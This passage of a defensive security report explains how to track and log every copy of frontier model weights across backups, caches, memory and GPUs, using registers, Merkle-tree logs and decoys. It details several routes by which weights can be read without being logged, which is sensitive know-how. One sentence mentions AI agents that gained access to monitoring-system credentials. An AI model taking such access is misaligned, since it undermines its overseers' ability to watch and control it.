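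The best remedy is to let people start backups and restores only through a request system like the one that handled R. Okafor's access. If that system also records the backup service's job number, investigators can match the person to the service's log entries. Staff should not be able to use the service's credentials directly, because they could then bypass the request system and the log would show only the service's name. This adds one short record per request, probably a few dozen a year for most checkpoints.

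This still does not identify an impersonated insider, but it gives investigators a person to interview, a device to examine and two approvers who may remember the request.

### Copies that outlast their logs

If a developer keeps a backup for a year and relies on the free AWS history, the record of who made the backup disappears after 90 days, while the backup remains for another 275. Even the five-week snapshots outlast Google's data-access entries, which are kept for 30 days as standard. On a snapshot's last day, nobody can check who read it in its first five days.

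Insider theft can go undetected for much longer than some access logs are kept. By the time Google confronted Linwei Ding, a log kept for 90 days would have contained none of his uploads, and one kept for 400 days would have lost the first five months of them.

The developer should keep the record of a copy's creation for as long as the copy exists and for some years afterwards. The eight-copy arrangement creates about one snapshot a week, so a year's creation records take up well under a megabyte.

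Records of reads take up more space. If 200 servers reload the model every week, their log entries total about 1.3 TB a year before compression, which is larger than the model itself. Logging them costs about $1,300 a year, plus storage. A company that can train a frontier model can afford this, but it may be a burden for a university partner. The developer could reduce the volume by having the servers fetch the files from a shared cache, but the servers' reads would no longer appear in the bucket's log.

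A company may also shorten its logs for good reasons, such as protecting the privacy of the people named in them. It could keep full entries for a year or two, then keep only a record of the account, the copy, the date and the amount of data. An investigator could still work out who had read which copy.

### What investigators could not reconstruct

In 2023 the incident-response company Mitiga reported that Google Cloud's storage logs were not detailed enough to investigate data theft effectively, even after a customer had switched on data-access logging. Help Net Security's *Google Cloud Platform allows data exfiltration without a (forensic) trace* explains that Google's logs used the same name for reading a file, downloading it, copying it to an outside location, and looking up its metadata, such as its size or date.

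Veronica Marinov, who wrote Mitiga's advisory, says in Dark Reading's *What Happened in That Cyberattack?* that the logs do not record events in enough detail. Suppose an attacker uses an employee's account for an hour and the log contains 200 entries, one for each file of the checkpoint. If Mitiga is right, the company could not tell from those entries alone whether the attacker had taken the whole model or only viewed a list of file details, so it would have to assume the whole model was taken.

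Google replied that it did not consider this a vulnerability and recommended some mitigations, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud storage may not be as secure as we'd all hope*. Google has a point, because the log does not give anyone extra access, but that does not help a developer find out whether its weights have been taken.

Mitiga's finding is more than three years old and may no longer hold in every detail. Google still leaves the logging off by default. A developer can check how much the log entries now show by downloading a harmless test file, looking up the metadata of another, and comparing the resulting entries.

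If the log entries for downloading files and looking up their details are alike, a record of outgoing traffic can often show which happened. Looking up the details of 200 files moves perhaps a few hundred kilobytes, while downloading them moves a terabyte. Traffic records need only one entry per connection for each short interval, so they take up far less space than the files. They are less helpful where servers routinely load the whole model, because one more terabyte may look normal. Giving the servers a different account from the one people use makes an unusual download easier to spot and adds no log entries.

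Cloud logs have improved since *Cloud Forensics*, a 2013 survey, found that they were scattered across many servers, that some disappeared with the machines that held them, and that many lacked the who, when, where and why of an event. AWS and Google log entries now normally include an account, a time and some form of network address. They still do not record why someone read a file, so an investigator has to look for the stated purpose in the approval record.

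Even a correctly configured log may be incomplete. According to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Block Store events* (9 January 2026), AWS services deliver entries to its logging system "on a best effort basis", which means AWS does not promise that every entry will arrive. A missing entry therefore does not prove that nothing happened.

Missing log entries matter more for some actions than others. If one entry in 10,000 went missing at random, a full read of a snapshot would lose about 190 of its 1.9 million entries, and the rest would still reveal the read. Sharing a snapshot creates a single entry, so one share in 10,000 would leave no trace in the log. A fault that stopped all logging for an hour could hide both actions.

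The developer can guard against this by listing its snapshots every day, along with the accounts that can read each one, and comparing the list with the log. The comparison would reveal a share whose log entry had gone missing, as long as the share was still in place when the list was made. Hourly lists would catch more short-lived shares, but for five snapshots they would produce about 44,000 lines a year instead of 1,825.

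## Why access logs miss copies in caches and working memory

A cloud provider can list a customer's snapshots because its own systems create them, but that list omits caches, which software on the customer's machines creates. A program that reads weights from a cache may send no request to central storage, in which case the storage log will not record the read.

### Why a large model needs caches

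A server must load the whole model before it can answer customers, and operators often start servers to update software, replace a failed machine or meet a rise in demand. Fetching the model from storage each time "can result in unmanageable start-up times", according to KServe's *Announcing* (2024), a release announcement for an open-source system that runs AI models on clusters of computers.

Dong's *Model Cache Proposal*, the 2024 design for KServe's cache, reported that a service running Llama 3 70B took 15 to 20 minutes to start, but only about one minute with a copy on the local disk. That model is about 140 GB. At the same rate, the one-terabyte model would take around two hours to start from storage and seven minutes from the local disk.

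Central storage can also become a bottleneck. If 200 servers each load a 1 TB model from a storage system that can send out 12.5 GB a second in total, the last server will have its model after almost four and a half hours. If each server instead reads a copy from its own disk at 5 GB a second, they can all finish in 200 seconds. Few developers would accept such delays to keep their storage logs complete, so protecting and logging caches is more realistic than banning them.

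### From central storage to the chip

A large service might move the weights through five places, with a copy in each.

| Place | Encryption | Who can read the weights | What could record a read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Encrypted at rest; the service decrypts for any account with permission | Accounts with permission to read the bucket | The data-access log, if someone has switched it on |
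| Shared cache | Depends on the product | Any account or machine that the cache accepts | The cache's own log, if it has one |
| Server's disk | Cached files are often unencrypted; disk encryption gives no protection from users of a running machine | Users and programs that the file permissions allow, and the machine's administrators | File-access auditing on the server |
| Main memory | Normally none | The program that runs the model, and the machine's administrators | Usually nothing |
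| Accelerator memory | None on current NVIDIA chips | The program that runs the model, and administrators unless confidential computing shuts them out | Usually nothing |

To read model weights from a central storage bucket through Mountpoint, a tool covered below, a program needs permission to fetch the file. If the customer controls the bucket's encryption with AWS's key service, the program also needs permission to use the key, according to AWS. Someone who opens the cached copy on a server's disk needs neither permission, because the server checks only its own file permissions.

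The shared cache can be a program instead of a folder. NVIDIA's *Model Caching* describes a setup where all the machines in a deployment use one central model server. When that server fetches a model from a bucket, the storage log records the server but not the machines that get the weights from the server.

### One read for 200 copies

If all 200 servers load the one-terabyte model from central storage, a complete log shows 200 reads, each with an account and a time. If the developer adds a shared cache, the first server's request makes the cache fetch the model, and the cache then supplies all 200 servers. The log shows one read, under the cache's account, although there are 200 copies on the servers' disks and another in the cache.

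The gap between the number of times the model is loaded and the number of reads logged grows with every restart. If the servers restart weekly and load the model from their own disks, they load it 10,400 times in a year, but central storage logs only one read.

A log can also suggest too many copies. KServe warns that if two settings for the cache's location disagree, its software fails to detect models it has already downloaded and keeps downloading them again. An investigator might then see dozens of reads by a machine that holds a single copy. An investigator cannot use the storage log to count copies, because it records only what left central storage and can suggest too many or too few.

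The shared cache should therefore keep its own log of which server received which file. If the checkpoint has 200 files, supplying 200 servers creates 40,000 entries, or about 40 MB at a kilobyte each. The developer can then compare the servers in this log with those that are supposed to run the model.

### Buckets that look like folders

Cloud Storage FUSE makes a Google storage bucket look like an ordinary folder on a server. Its file cache is off until an operator chooses a directory for it. After that, FUSE caches every file a program reads, unless the operator sets a filter. Even if a program reads only the start of a file, FUSE copies the whole file to the cache. Google Cloud's *Overview of caching in Cloud Storage FUSE* says that reads of files not in the cache, including first-time reads, go to Cloud Storage. Other reads can come from the server's disk.

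Google Cloud's product guide says that the cache stores files encrypted, but the documentation published with the source code says "unencrypted". Both state that any user or process with access to the cache directory can read the files, so a developer should assume that the cache itself gives no protection. Google recommends restricting access to the directory, which does not reduce performance.

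By default, the cache can use all the space in its directory, and it removes the least recently used files only when it runs out of room. Files may also remain after someone disconnects the bucket or restarts the software, so Google recommends deleting the directory's contents then. If the operator gives the server to another team without doing this, that team could receive a full copy of the model.

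An operator can also exclude the weight files from the cache by name. The operator then can't use the cache directory to download many parts of a large file at once, which Google Cloud says can load models up to nine times faster.

Saving a checkpoint can also leave a copy on the server. Recent versions of FUSE normally upload a new file as the program writes it, but in some cases they first build the file in a temporary directory. If the program never finishes saving, the temporary file stays there until someone unmounts the bucket. A clean-up script therefore has to cover the temporary directory as well.

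Amazon's equivalent is Mountpoint for Amazon S3. Its cache is meant to reduce both delays and the number of requests to storage, according to AWS's code documentation, *mountpoint-s3-fs 0.9.3*. Fewer requests mean fewer log entries. AWS's *Configuring and using Mountpoint* warns that the local cache is unencrypted and advises customers to restrict access to it.

Mountpoint clears its local cache when it connects to the bucket and again when it disconnects. This is safer than Google's approach. But if the server crashes, it doesn't disconnect properly, and its cache may survive until Mountpoint next starts. If the operator retires the machine after the crash, someone has to wipe the disk.

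Mountpoint can also use a shared cache in a separate bucket, but only for files of up to 1 MB, and weight files are usually far larger. The shared cache could still store small files that describe the model's architecture, and anyone with access to the bucket can read them. Mountpoint never deletes files from this cache, so AWS recommends a rule that makes them expire. The developer also has to include this bucket in its data-access logging.

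### Download folders and cluster caches

Hugging Face's software for downloading models keeps them in one cache, which other programs on the machine can share. *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the cache is usually in the user's home directory. The files are unencrypted and stay there until somebody deletes them. Many organisations back up home directories, so a model that a researcher downloaded for an afternoon's work may end up in a backup.

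A user can move the cache to a shared folder. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, has a shared cache folder for everyone on its computing cluster. According to CAIS's *Storage*, administrators maintain it and regularly add popular models so users don't fill their own storage allowance. This is sensible for published models. If a company put private weights in such a folder, anyone with permission to read the folder could read the weights, whether or not they were approved to access the original.

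Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes a store in which each file's location depends on its contents, with links that give the files readable names. This layout makes copies easier to find, because a scan can look for the identifiers of a known checkpoint without reading a terabyte of data. However, deleting only the link leaves the weights in place.

KServe runs on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a cluster of machines called nodes. When an administrator lists a model for caching, KServe starts a download job on each chosen node. A complete central storage log contains one read per node, under the job's credentials. Several services on the same node can then read the local copy, and central storage has no record of those reads.

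The cache folder on each node has to belong to user ID 1000. Many Linux systems give this ID to the first ordinary account they create, so a developer should check that no person or unrelated program on the node has it. Dong's design also excluded authentication and authorisation for models, and let different teams' areas of the cluster share a cached model. A developer can separate the teams by reserving a group of nodes for restricted models, but some hardware will sit idle when those models are not in use.

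KServe does not remove old models automatically, so Dong remarked that "technically this is not a cache." A model stays until an administrator deletes its entry, and KServe should block that deletion while a service is using the model. KServe's *LocalModel Installation* lists deleting cached models as an optional step when uninstalling the feature. The developer should make this step compulsory for private weights.

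KServe already lists which nodes have a copy of each model. Investigators can use this list to find machines to examine, but it does not show who read the files on them.

Training clusters often use a parallel file system, which spreads each file over many storage machines so that thousands of processors can read it at once. Some of these systems act as a cache for a bucket. Amazon File Cache, for example, saves each file's owner and permissions alongside the copy in the bucket, according to AWS. These permissions are separate from the bucket's access policy, so if the developer removes an engineer only from the policy, the engineer may still be able to read the weights on the cluster.

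Parallel file systems commonly encrypt their disks but decrypt the data for any machine connected to the file system. Old checkpoints stay until a person or a clean-up rule deletes them. Lustre, a widely used parallel file system, records in its change log when files are created and deleted, and administrators can have it record when files are opened too. Training programs may open data files millions of times, so it helps to put checkpoints on a separate file system and log openings only there.

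### Reading a cached file after losing permission

Suppose an engineer loses access to the storage bucket, but the server she uses has a cached copy of the weights. Until the cache entry expires, Cloud Storage FUSE returns the file without contacting Google's storage service, so the service cannot refuse the request.

The default expiry time is 60 seconds. At 5 GB a second, a program could read 300 GB in that time, which is more than the whole model at half a byte per parameter. Google Cloud sets the expiry time to infinite by default on high-performance machines, which probably include many of the servers that run large models.

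Mountpoint's local cache also has a default time limit of 60 seconds, according to Scality, a storage company that packages the tool. After that, Mountpoint checks whether the original has changed before using the cached copy.

These checks offer less protection than they seem to, because the software usually contacts storage under the server's own account, which still has permission after the engineer loses hers. She may also be able to open the cache directory directly, bypassing the expiry time. Even changing the file's permissions does not stop a program that already has the file open from reading it, because Linux checks permissions when the program opens the file.

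To end someone's access, the developer should disable their login on every server with a cached copy, stop their running programs and remove their permission to read the cache directory. The cached copy can stay if other people still need the model. The usual test of the person's old credentials should include trying to open the cached file.

Operators can also set FUSE's expiry time to zero. FUSE then checks with Cloud Storage that the cached version is current before using it, which adds a short delay and about 200 small requests for a 200-file model. Google's log records these requests if data-access logging is on, but they may look the same as downloads if Mitiga's 2023 finding still holds. The log also doesn't show when someone opens the cache directory directly.

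### Encrypting, wiping and auditing a server's cache

A developer can protect a cache by encrypting it with a new key for each job. When the job starts, a key service sends the server a random key, which the server keeps only in memory. The server encrypts the weights as it writes them to the cache. When the job ends, the server and the key service discard the key, so nobody can read the files left on the disk, even if the server crashed before deleting them.

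The documentation for these caches gives no figures for how much time encryption adds. If one processor core can decrypt 2 GB a second, it needs more than eight minutes for 1 TB, while 16 cores need about half a minute. A developer should time this on its own servers. Encryption also doesn't protect the weights from the server's administrators while the job is running, because the key is in memory.

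If each job doesn't have its own key, the server needs to wipe the cache when the job ends. Debian's manual for s3fs, another tool that makes a bucket look like a folder, lists an option to delete the cache when the program starts and exits. Wiping at the start removes files left behind by a crash.

Both remedies force the next job to fetch the model again. By Dong's figures, a 140 GB model takes 15 to 20 minutes to start without the cache and about one minute with it. Wiping after every job is reasonable for research servers that different people use in turn. For a server that runs the same model all year, the developer could keep the cache through ordinary restarts and wipe it when the machine changes purpose.

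File-access auditing can catch accesses that the storage log misses, as it does for restored backups. Linux can record each time someone opens a file in a chosen directory, along with the user and the program. This should slow the server very little, because it opens only a few hundred files and then spends minutes reading them.

Here too, the servers should send audit entries to separate storage that their own administrators can't reach. Auditing can still miss copies, because someone with control of the machine can read the disk without opening the files in the usual way, and a program that legitimately opens the weights may pass them on. The company also needs to limit who can administer the servers.

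### Weights in main memory

Linux keeps recently read files in spare main memory in case a program needs them again, so part of a model can stay there after the program that loaded it has stopped. An administrator can also read a running program's memory. A storage log cannot record this because the read does not go through the storage service.

The operating system can also write the contents of memory to disk. When a program crashes, Linux may save the program's memory to a file so that engineers can look for the fault. When memory runs short, the operating system may move some of its contents to disk. Either could leave weights where nobody expects them. A developer can switch off both features on servers that load private weights, but crashes then become harder to investigate, and each server needs enough memory to run without using the disk as overflow.

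### Weights in accelerator memory

Most accelerators are GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. A GPU has its own fast memory, which holds the weights while the model is running. If a model needs eight GPUs, each holds about an eighth of the weights, so a thief would need the contents of all eight, but a host administrator who controls the server's software can reach them all.

With confidential computing, the hardware blocks the administrator's request and encrypts the weights on their way from the main processor to the GPU. But *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the weights remain unencrypted in the GPU's memory, even on NVIDIA chips that support confidential computing. The chip reads the weights for every pass through the model, and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Someone with physical access who got around the chip's access controls could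 still read them.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies that estimate that confidential computing adds about 10 to 20 per cent to delay. If capacity falls in proportion, a service with 200 servers would need roughly 20 to 40 more.

Confidential computing also has to cover every machine that handles the weights, because the weights are exposed on any server that lacks it. According to Jain and colleagues, the largest protected group is a single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, and the protection does not extend to ordinary network links between racks.

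### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

CloakLM, software that Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, makes it harder to rebuild a working model from the stolen contents of GPU memory. The software that runs a model normally stores the weights in long, continuous stretches of memory, in a predictable order. Someone who obtains the raw contents can use this order to work out which numbers belong to which layer.

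CloakLM disrupts this by loading the layers in random order and scattering the weights across memory in 2 MB blocks. The running program has a map of the blocks, so its answers do not change. CloakLM also fills the link between the main processor and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over it.

Jain and colleagues tested the scattering on copied GPU memory, with an attacker who knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against. The attacker tried different orders of the blocks until the model gave that answer. The attack recovered 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but failed to recover even 64 MB in the same time with it. Those 64 MB consist of 32 blocks, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

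Blind guessing fails because of that number, but a real thief may not have to guess. Each block still contains 2 MB of readable weights. If the developer built its model from a public one, as Mistral did with Miqu, a thief could probably put many blocks in order by comparing them with the public version. Jain and colleagues did not test this. They say they aim to make theft harder, and that determined attackers may eventually get around the defence.

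The evidence about the link to the GPU is weaker. Jain and colleagues simulated a recording device instead of attaching one, and tested it on a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. With the layers in random order, the stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level of chance. They did not repeat this test with a language model. In a separate measurement, the extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still short if nobody is watching the machine.

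CloakLM mostly slows start-up. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion, or a little over a second per billion. At that rate, a model with 500 billion parameters would take almost ten minutes longer to load, although GPUs with separate links might share the work. Scattering the blocks took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Jain and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in the answers when CloakLM moved the blocks about once every 1,000 steps, but more frequent moves reduced performance.

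CloakLM assumes that the server's operating system, drivers and administrators are trustworthy. It is meant to stop attackers outside that server, such as another customer in the same data centre or a technician who attaches a device to the hardware. It does not protect against the developer's own administrator, who could read the map of the blocks. Confidential computing does protect against that insider, and a developer that rents its servers could use both.

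## Building a register of copies and logs that cannot be quietly changed

No single log covers every copy of a model, but a developer can keep a list of the copies that ought to exist, called a copy register, and regularly check it against its storage, keys and network traffic. RAND expects developers to control all copies of the weights from SL2 upwards, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a registry of the places that hold them. For the register to count as evidence, insiders must be unable to change it, or the logs that support it, undetected.

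### One entry for each copy

The register starts with the checkpoint's hash, which was 7c1e…b94d in R. Okafor's access request. The hash can also expose a wrong label. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, required every checkpoint in a training series to have a different hash. Pythia-2.8B, an open model with published checkpoints from many stages of its training, failed this check because files with different checkpoint labels contained identical weights in one widely copied version. A developer that relied on labels could destroy one such checkpoint and wrongly report that the weights were gone.

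Each copy of the checkpoint then gets its own entry. Suppose an evaluation team wants to test the one-terabyte model at half a byte per parameter. The entry for the 250-gigabyte version might look like this, with invented names and values:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Copy | C-0009 |
| Original checkpoint | 7c1e…b94d |
| This version | Half a byte per parameter, 250 GB; own hash 2fa8…07d3 |
| Parent copy | C-0001, the original in the bucket |
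| Made by | Conversion job 5512, with the program version and settings |
| Place | Evaluation server 14 |
| Owner | T. Adeyemi, evaluation team |
| Key | K-118, used for this copy only |
| Purpose and grant | Accuracy tests; WA-2431 |
| Created and expires | 12 November 2026; 19 November 2026 |

On the expiry date, the owner has to destroy the copy or give a reason for keeping it longer. Without a date, the copy would probably stay until someone needed the disk space.

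The software that makes a copy should also enter it in the register, because people forget. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes such a system for further training of DeepSeek-V4 models. Each stage, from training to evaluation, saves a record beside the files it produces and sends a duplicate to a central registry. The record beside the files shows where they came from even if the registry is unavailable, which would also help a research partner that cannot see the developer's register. However, a thief can delete that record. Zhang and colleagues list removing metadata among the ways to hide a model's origin, so investigators should rely on the central record.

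Some copies need different entries. A snapshot's entry lists its identifier and the checkpoints that were on the disk when it was taken, and a test restore can confirm those checkpoints. If 200 servers hold cached copies, the register can draw its 200 entries automatically from the shared cache's log. Copies in memory last only as long as the programs that load them are running, so the register need only list the servers that may run the model.

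A complete register would also show a thief where to find the least protected copy. Few people should be able to read all of it, and the system should log their searches.

### Versions that a hash misses

Suppose the checkpoint consists of 200 files of 5 GB each, and someone repackages it as 100 files of 10 GB. The weights are unchanged, but every file has a new hash. The developer can still identify the copy by also hashing each layer's weights in a fixed order, because the result does not depend on how the weights are split into files. Rounding or fine-tuning changes the weights, so these hashes would no longer match.

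The register therefore has to record each version's parent when someone makes the version. The conversion program can record the hashes of the files it read and produced, along with the settings it used, and then sign the record. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) similarly recommends tying each derived model cryptographically to its verified predecessor, because file checksums alone give too little protection once models pass between organisations. An investigator can then follow the links from the original to all its registered descendants.

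This history is hard to fill in later. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that rerunning the training cannot establish how a checkpoint was trained, because training does not give exactly the same result each time. Rounding the weights is more predictable, so if investigators find an unknown 250 GB version, they can convert the original with the program they suspect was used and compare the hashes, as long as they use the right settings.

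If nobody registered a file, its weights can still suggest which model it came from, but they can't show who made the file or why. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that researchers have reconstructed models' family trees from the weights alone. It also warns that the watermarks some models leave in their output can become undetectable after someone fine-tunes, merges or rounds the weights.

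*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a much fuller history, with a snapshot at every training step, to help show that nobody has secretly altered the model. For the one-terabyte model, a snapshot that includes the data needed to resume training is 5 TB, so 100,000 steps would produce 500,000 TB. The paper acknowledges that a scalable version needs more research. Each snapshot would also be another copy to protect. Hashing the checkpoints that the developer already saves seems a better compromise, since a thief cannot use a hash to run the model. The paper also recommends an independent check that the model in service matches the approved checkpoint, and the hashes support this check.

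### Key-use logs

Many reads that the owner's storage log misses, such as those of restored backups and shared snapshots, can't be made without a decryption key if the owner controls the encryption. The key service can record who asked for the key and when.

These records are less useful if one key protects many files. If the developer used the same key for the checkpoint, its backups and a thousand unrelated files, an investigator could not tell from the key alone which file someone had opened. Some storage services also reuse a temporary key across a whole bucket to reduce requests, so one log entry may cover hundreds of reads. Giving each copy its own key makes the log much clearer, and the developer can later destroy that key without affecting other copies.

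The log also misses reads made with a key already held in memory. If a server fetches its key when it starts and then runs for six months, the log has one entry, however often someone reads the weights. The developer could make each server request the key again every four hours. For 200 servers, this would create 438,000 entries a year, or less than half a gigabyte at a kilobyte each. The entries would show which machines could still read the weights, but not how often they did so. If a program writes the decrypted weights to another disk, reading that copy requires no key, so the developer has to find it by other means.

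### Comparing the register with the systems

Reconciliation means comparing the copies in the register with independent evidence and investigating every difference. A weekly check could work like this:

1. The security team saves the register as it stands at a fixed time and works out which copies, key requests and transfers it should expect.
2. It scans all the company's storage, including caches and separate backup accounts, and lists the snapshots. It looks for known hashes and for large groups of files that are not in the register.
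3. It matches every machine that received a key to a register entry and a grant.
4. It adds up the data that moved between each pair of machines and compares the totals with the registered copying.
5. It investigates the differences and adds the findings as new entries, leaving the old ones unchanged.

The scan's size threshold must be low enough to catch smaller versions too. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. It also warns that a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the 250 GB version is 62.5 GB, so the team could investigate any unregistered group of files above 50 GB. RAND suggests leaving a large margin for further compression, so a cautious developer would set the threshold lower.

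Suppose the team checks the systems outside the customer service for the week of 9 to 15 November. The register lists the eight full copies from the earlier example and the evaluation team's C-0009.

| Evidence | Expected from the register | Found | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage scan | 9 copies | 10 copies | 250 GB of files on test server 22 |
| Key-use log | 2 machines received keys | 3 machines | Machine R3 received the backup's key on 11 November |
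| Data moved | 1.25 TB | 2.5 TB | 1 TB from the backup to R3, then 250 GB from R3 to test server 22 |

The scan found one extra copy, but the other evidence suggests there were two. Somebody restored the full backup to R3, made a 4-bit version and sent that version to the test server. R3's disk was gone by the time of the scan.

The team finds the backup service in the key log and traces the service's job number to an engineer who had approval to test a restore. She explains that she made the smaller version to check that the restored model worked. The team repeats her conversion from the original and gets the same hash, which supports her account of where the files came from. The team then registers both copies with their parents, confirms that R3's disk is gone, and has the extra version destroyed. It also changes the restore tool to create register entries automatically.

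A missing copy needs investigation too. If the register lists ten copies and the scan finds nine, someone may have deleted the tenth without recording it, or removed the drive it was on.

The three types of evidence make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A weekly scan has a one-in-seven chance of finding a copy that exists for a single day, but the copying may still appear in the key log and the traffic records. Traffic totals can be misleading on a busy network. If 200 servers each load 1 TB in a week, an unexplained 1 per cent of the traffic is 2 TB, enough for eight copies stored at half a byte per parameter. The team therefore has to compare traffic for each pair of machines instead of accepting a small percentage error in the total.

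Future hardware might add evidence from the AI chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss secure processors that could save snapshots of a chip's memory or compare its contents with the work that a data centre has declared. A developer could use this to detect that a chip had loaded the weights even if no storage log recorded the read. Saving a hash of the memory would be safer than saving a snapshot, which would be another copy of the weights. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for testing in less than two years, but said most of the mechanisms they covered needed years of research.

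### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The comparison is only as reliable as the records it uses. A tamper-evident log does not prevent someone from changing old records, but it lets others detect the change. The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the latest record and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(record 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, record 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, record 3)

H is the hash function. With SHA-256, a common choice, every hash is 32 bytes long. If someone alters record 2, h₂ changes, and so do all the hashes after it. An auditor who had saved h₃ before the change could recompute it from the log and see that the two values differ.

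In a classic hash chain, an auditor who wants to check one old record against the latest hash has to work through every later link. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with such a chain, while their own design needed 3 KB.

They based it on a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. Suppose a log contains eight records, one for the creation of each full copy of the checkpoint:

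1. The system hashes each record, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which leaves four.
3. It does the same again, which leaves two.
4. It hashes those two together to produce a single hash, called the root.

To prove that record 4 is in the log, the system gives the auditor three hashes: the one for record 3, the combined hash for records 1 and 2, and the combined hash for records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 4, joins the result with the hash for record 3, and hashes the pair, then repeats this step with each of the other two hashes in turn. If the final result equals the root, record 4 is in the log and nobody has changed it since the system calculated that root.

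Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one record among a million takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

The auditor can also check that the log has only grown. Suppose she saved the root when the log had four records, and it now has eight. She needs only the combined hash for records 5 to 8. If she hashes her old root together with it and gets the new root, the first four records are still there and unchanged. For a log of a million records, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

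Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to the certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity. Its public logs let website owners notice false certificates issued for their sites. *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for version 2.0, describes its tree as essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's and says the mechanism could log any kind of data. A developer would keep its records of weights private and share only the roots and the proofs that an auditor needs.

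The extra work is manageable. Crosby and Wallach's prototype could add 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. At that speed, logging the 1.9 million entries from one full read of a snapshot would take about 18 minutes. The system could also put high-volume logs into hourly files and add only each file's hash to the tree.

### Outside witnesses and false entries

An administrator who controls the whole log can alter a record and then recalculate every hash that depends on it. The developer therefore has to send each new root hash promptly to someone the administrator does not control, such as an outside auditor. If the developer sends roots daily, an insider could have up to a day to rewrite new records undetected. Sending them hourly would cut this to an hour. A year of hourly roots takes up about 280 KB.

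The witness has to use the roots to check the log because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. Their design assumes at least one incorruptible auditor. If there are several witnesses, a dishonest log operator could show each of them a different history. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and leave the solution outside their specification. Witnesses can detect it by comparing the roots they have received.

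Even with honest witnesses, the log's proofs cannot show that the system recorded every event. If an administrator reads weights from memory and nothing records it, the log is incomplete but all its proofs are still valid. Logging systems can number their entries and send a short "still running" message every minute. A gap in the numbers or a missing message can then reveal lost entries or a fault, but not a read that no system was set up to record.

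A Merkle tree also cannot show that an entry is true. Linwei Ding's badge record would have passed every check in the tree, even though a colleague had scanned the badge while Ding was in China. The developer needs a second source to check such an entry, so reconciliation is at least as important as the tree.

### Protecting the logs and keeping them long enough

An insider who deletes the whole log leaves obvious evidence of tampering, but investigators still lose the records. The developer should keep a second copy in write-once storage, which accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. RAND requires a "write-but-no-edit system" for records of sensitive interactions at SL2. At SL4, it also calls for hardware protection, such as a data diode, a link that lets data travel in only one direction. Servers can then send records to a separate network,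 but nobody can use the link to edit them.

Write-once products differ in how well they resist insiders. Some enforce the rule in software on ordinary disks, so a person with full administrative rights and physical access may be able to bypass it. Crosby and Wallach similarly criticized commercial "write only" appliances because their security depends on the appliances working correctly. Storing the roots with an outside witness lets the developer detect a storage failure.

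Separate teams should administer the weights and the log, and the weights team should have no power over the log. A thief who wanted to remove the evidence would then need a partner in the other team. Changes to logging settings should require approval from both teams, because switching off a log can be as harmful as editing it. Passwords for monitoring systems need the same protection, as the OpenAI agents' access to such credentials showed.

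Investigators also need accurate clocks to put events from different systems in order. Okafor's access ended at 15:58. If a server's clock were five minutes slow, a read at 16:01 would appear in its log at 15:56, before the revocation. All the systems should synchronise with the same time source, and the log should record both the sender's timestamp and the time each entry arrived.

Witnesses can also help establish when a record was made. An auditor's receipt for a root shows that the records under it existed by the time of the receipt. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extended this kind of history to several services that do not trust one another, by linking their timelines. If a developer's log entry includes a value that the auditor published on Tuesday morning, the developer must have made the entry after that. If the auditor then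 receives the developer's next root on Tuesday evening, the entry must have been made between those two times.

The developer should keep a copy's records until after it has destroyed the copy and all its descendants. A stolen copy may last indefinitely, so it is sensible to keep the register and the roots permanently. Ten thousand entries of 2 KB each would take only 20 MB. The records of individual reads are much larger. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete old events from such records under an agreed rule while proving that nobody has removed anything else.

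### Decoy weights

The developer can also look for gaps by planting a decoy, a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to. Any attempt to read it triggers an alert. RAND includes decoys at SL3, but notes that many experts think they do not work.

A decoy can reveal reads that the storage log missed. If the weekly scan finds the decoy's hash on another machine but the log has no record of anyone reading it, someone or some process must have copied it by a route the log does not cover. The cause may be an ordinary backup job, in which case the developer has found a backup that was missing from its register. A small file containing a fake password can work similarly, because the login system can raise an alert when someone tries the password, even if no log recorded them reading the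 file.

The security team can also use decoys for drills. It can restore one from a backup, read another through a shared cache and open a third on a server's disk, then check which logs recorded each action. Drills are probably the most dependable use of decoys because they don't rely on a thief opening one, and an insider who works with the real checkpoint every day has little reason to touch a fake.

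Decoys should not appear in the ordinary register, or anyone who could read it would know which files to avoid. A few members of the security team can keep a separate list. To deter theft, RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors their use of the weights, but it says most of them should not know about the decoys.

### One evidence file

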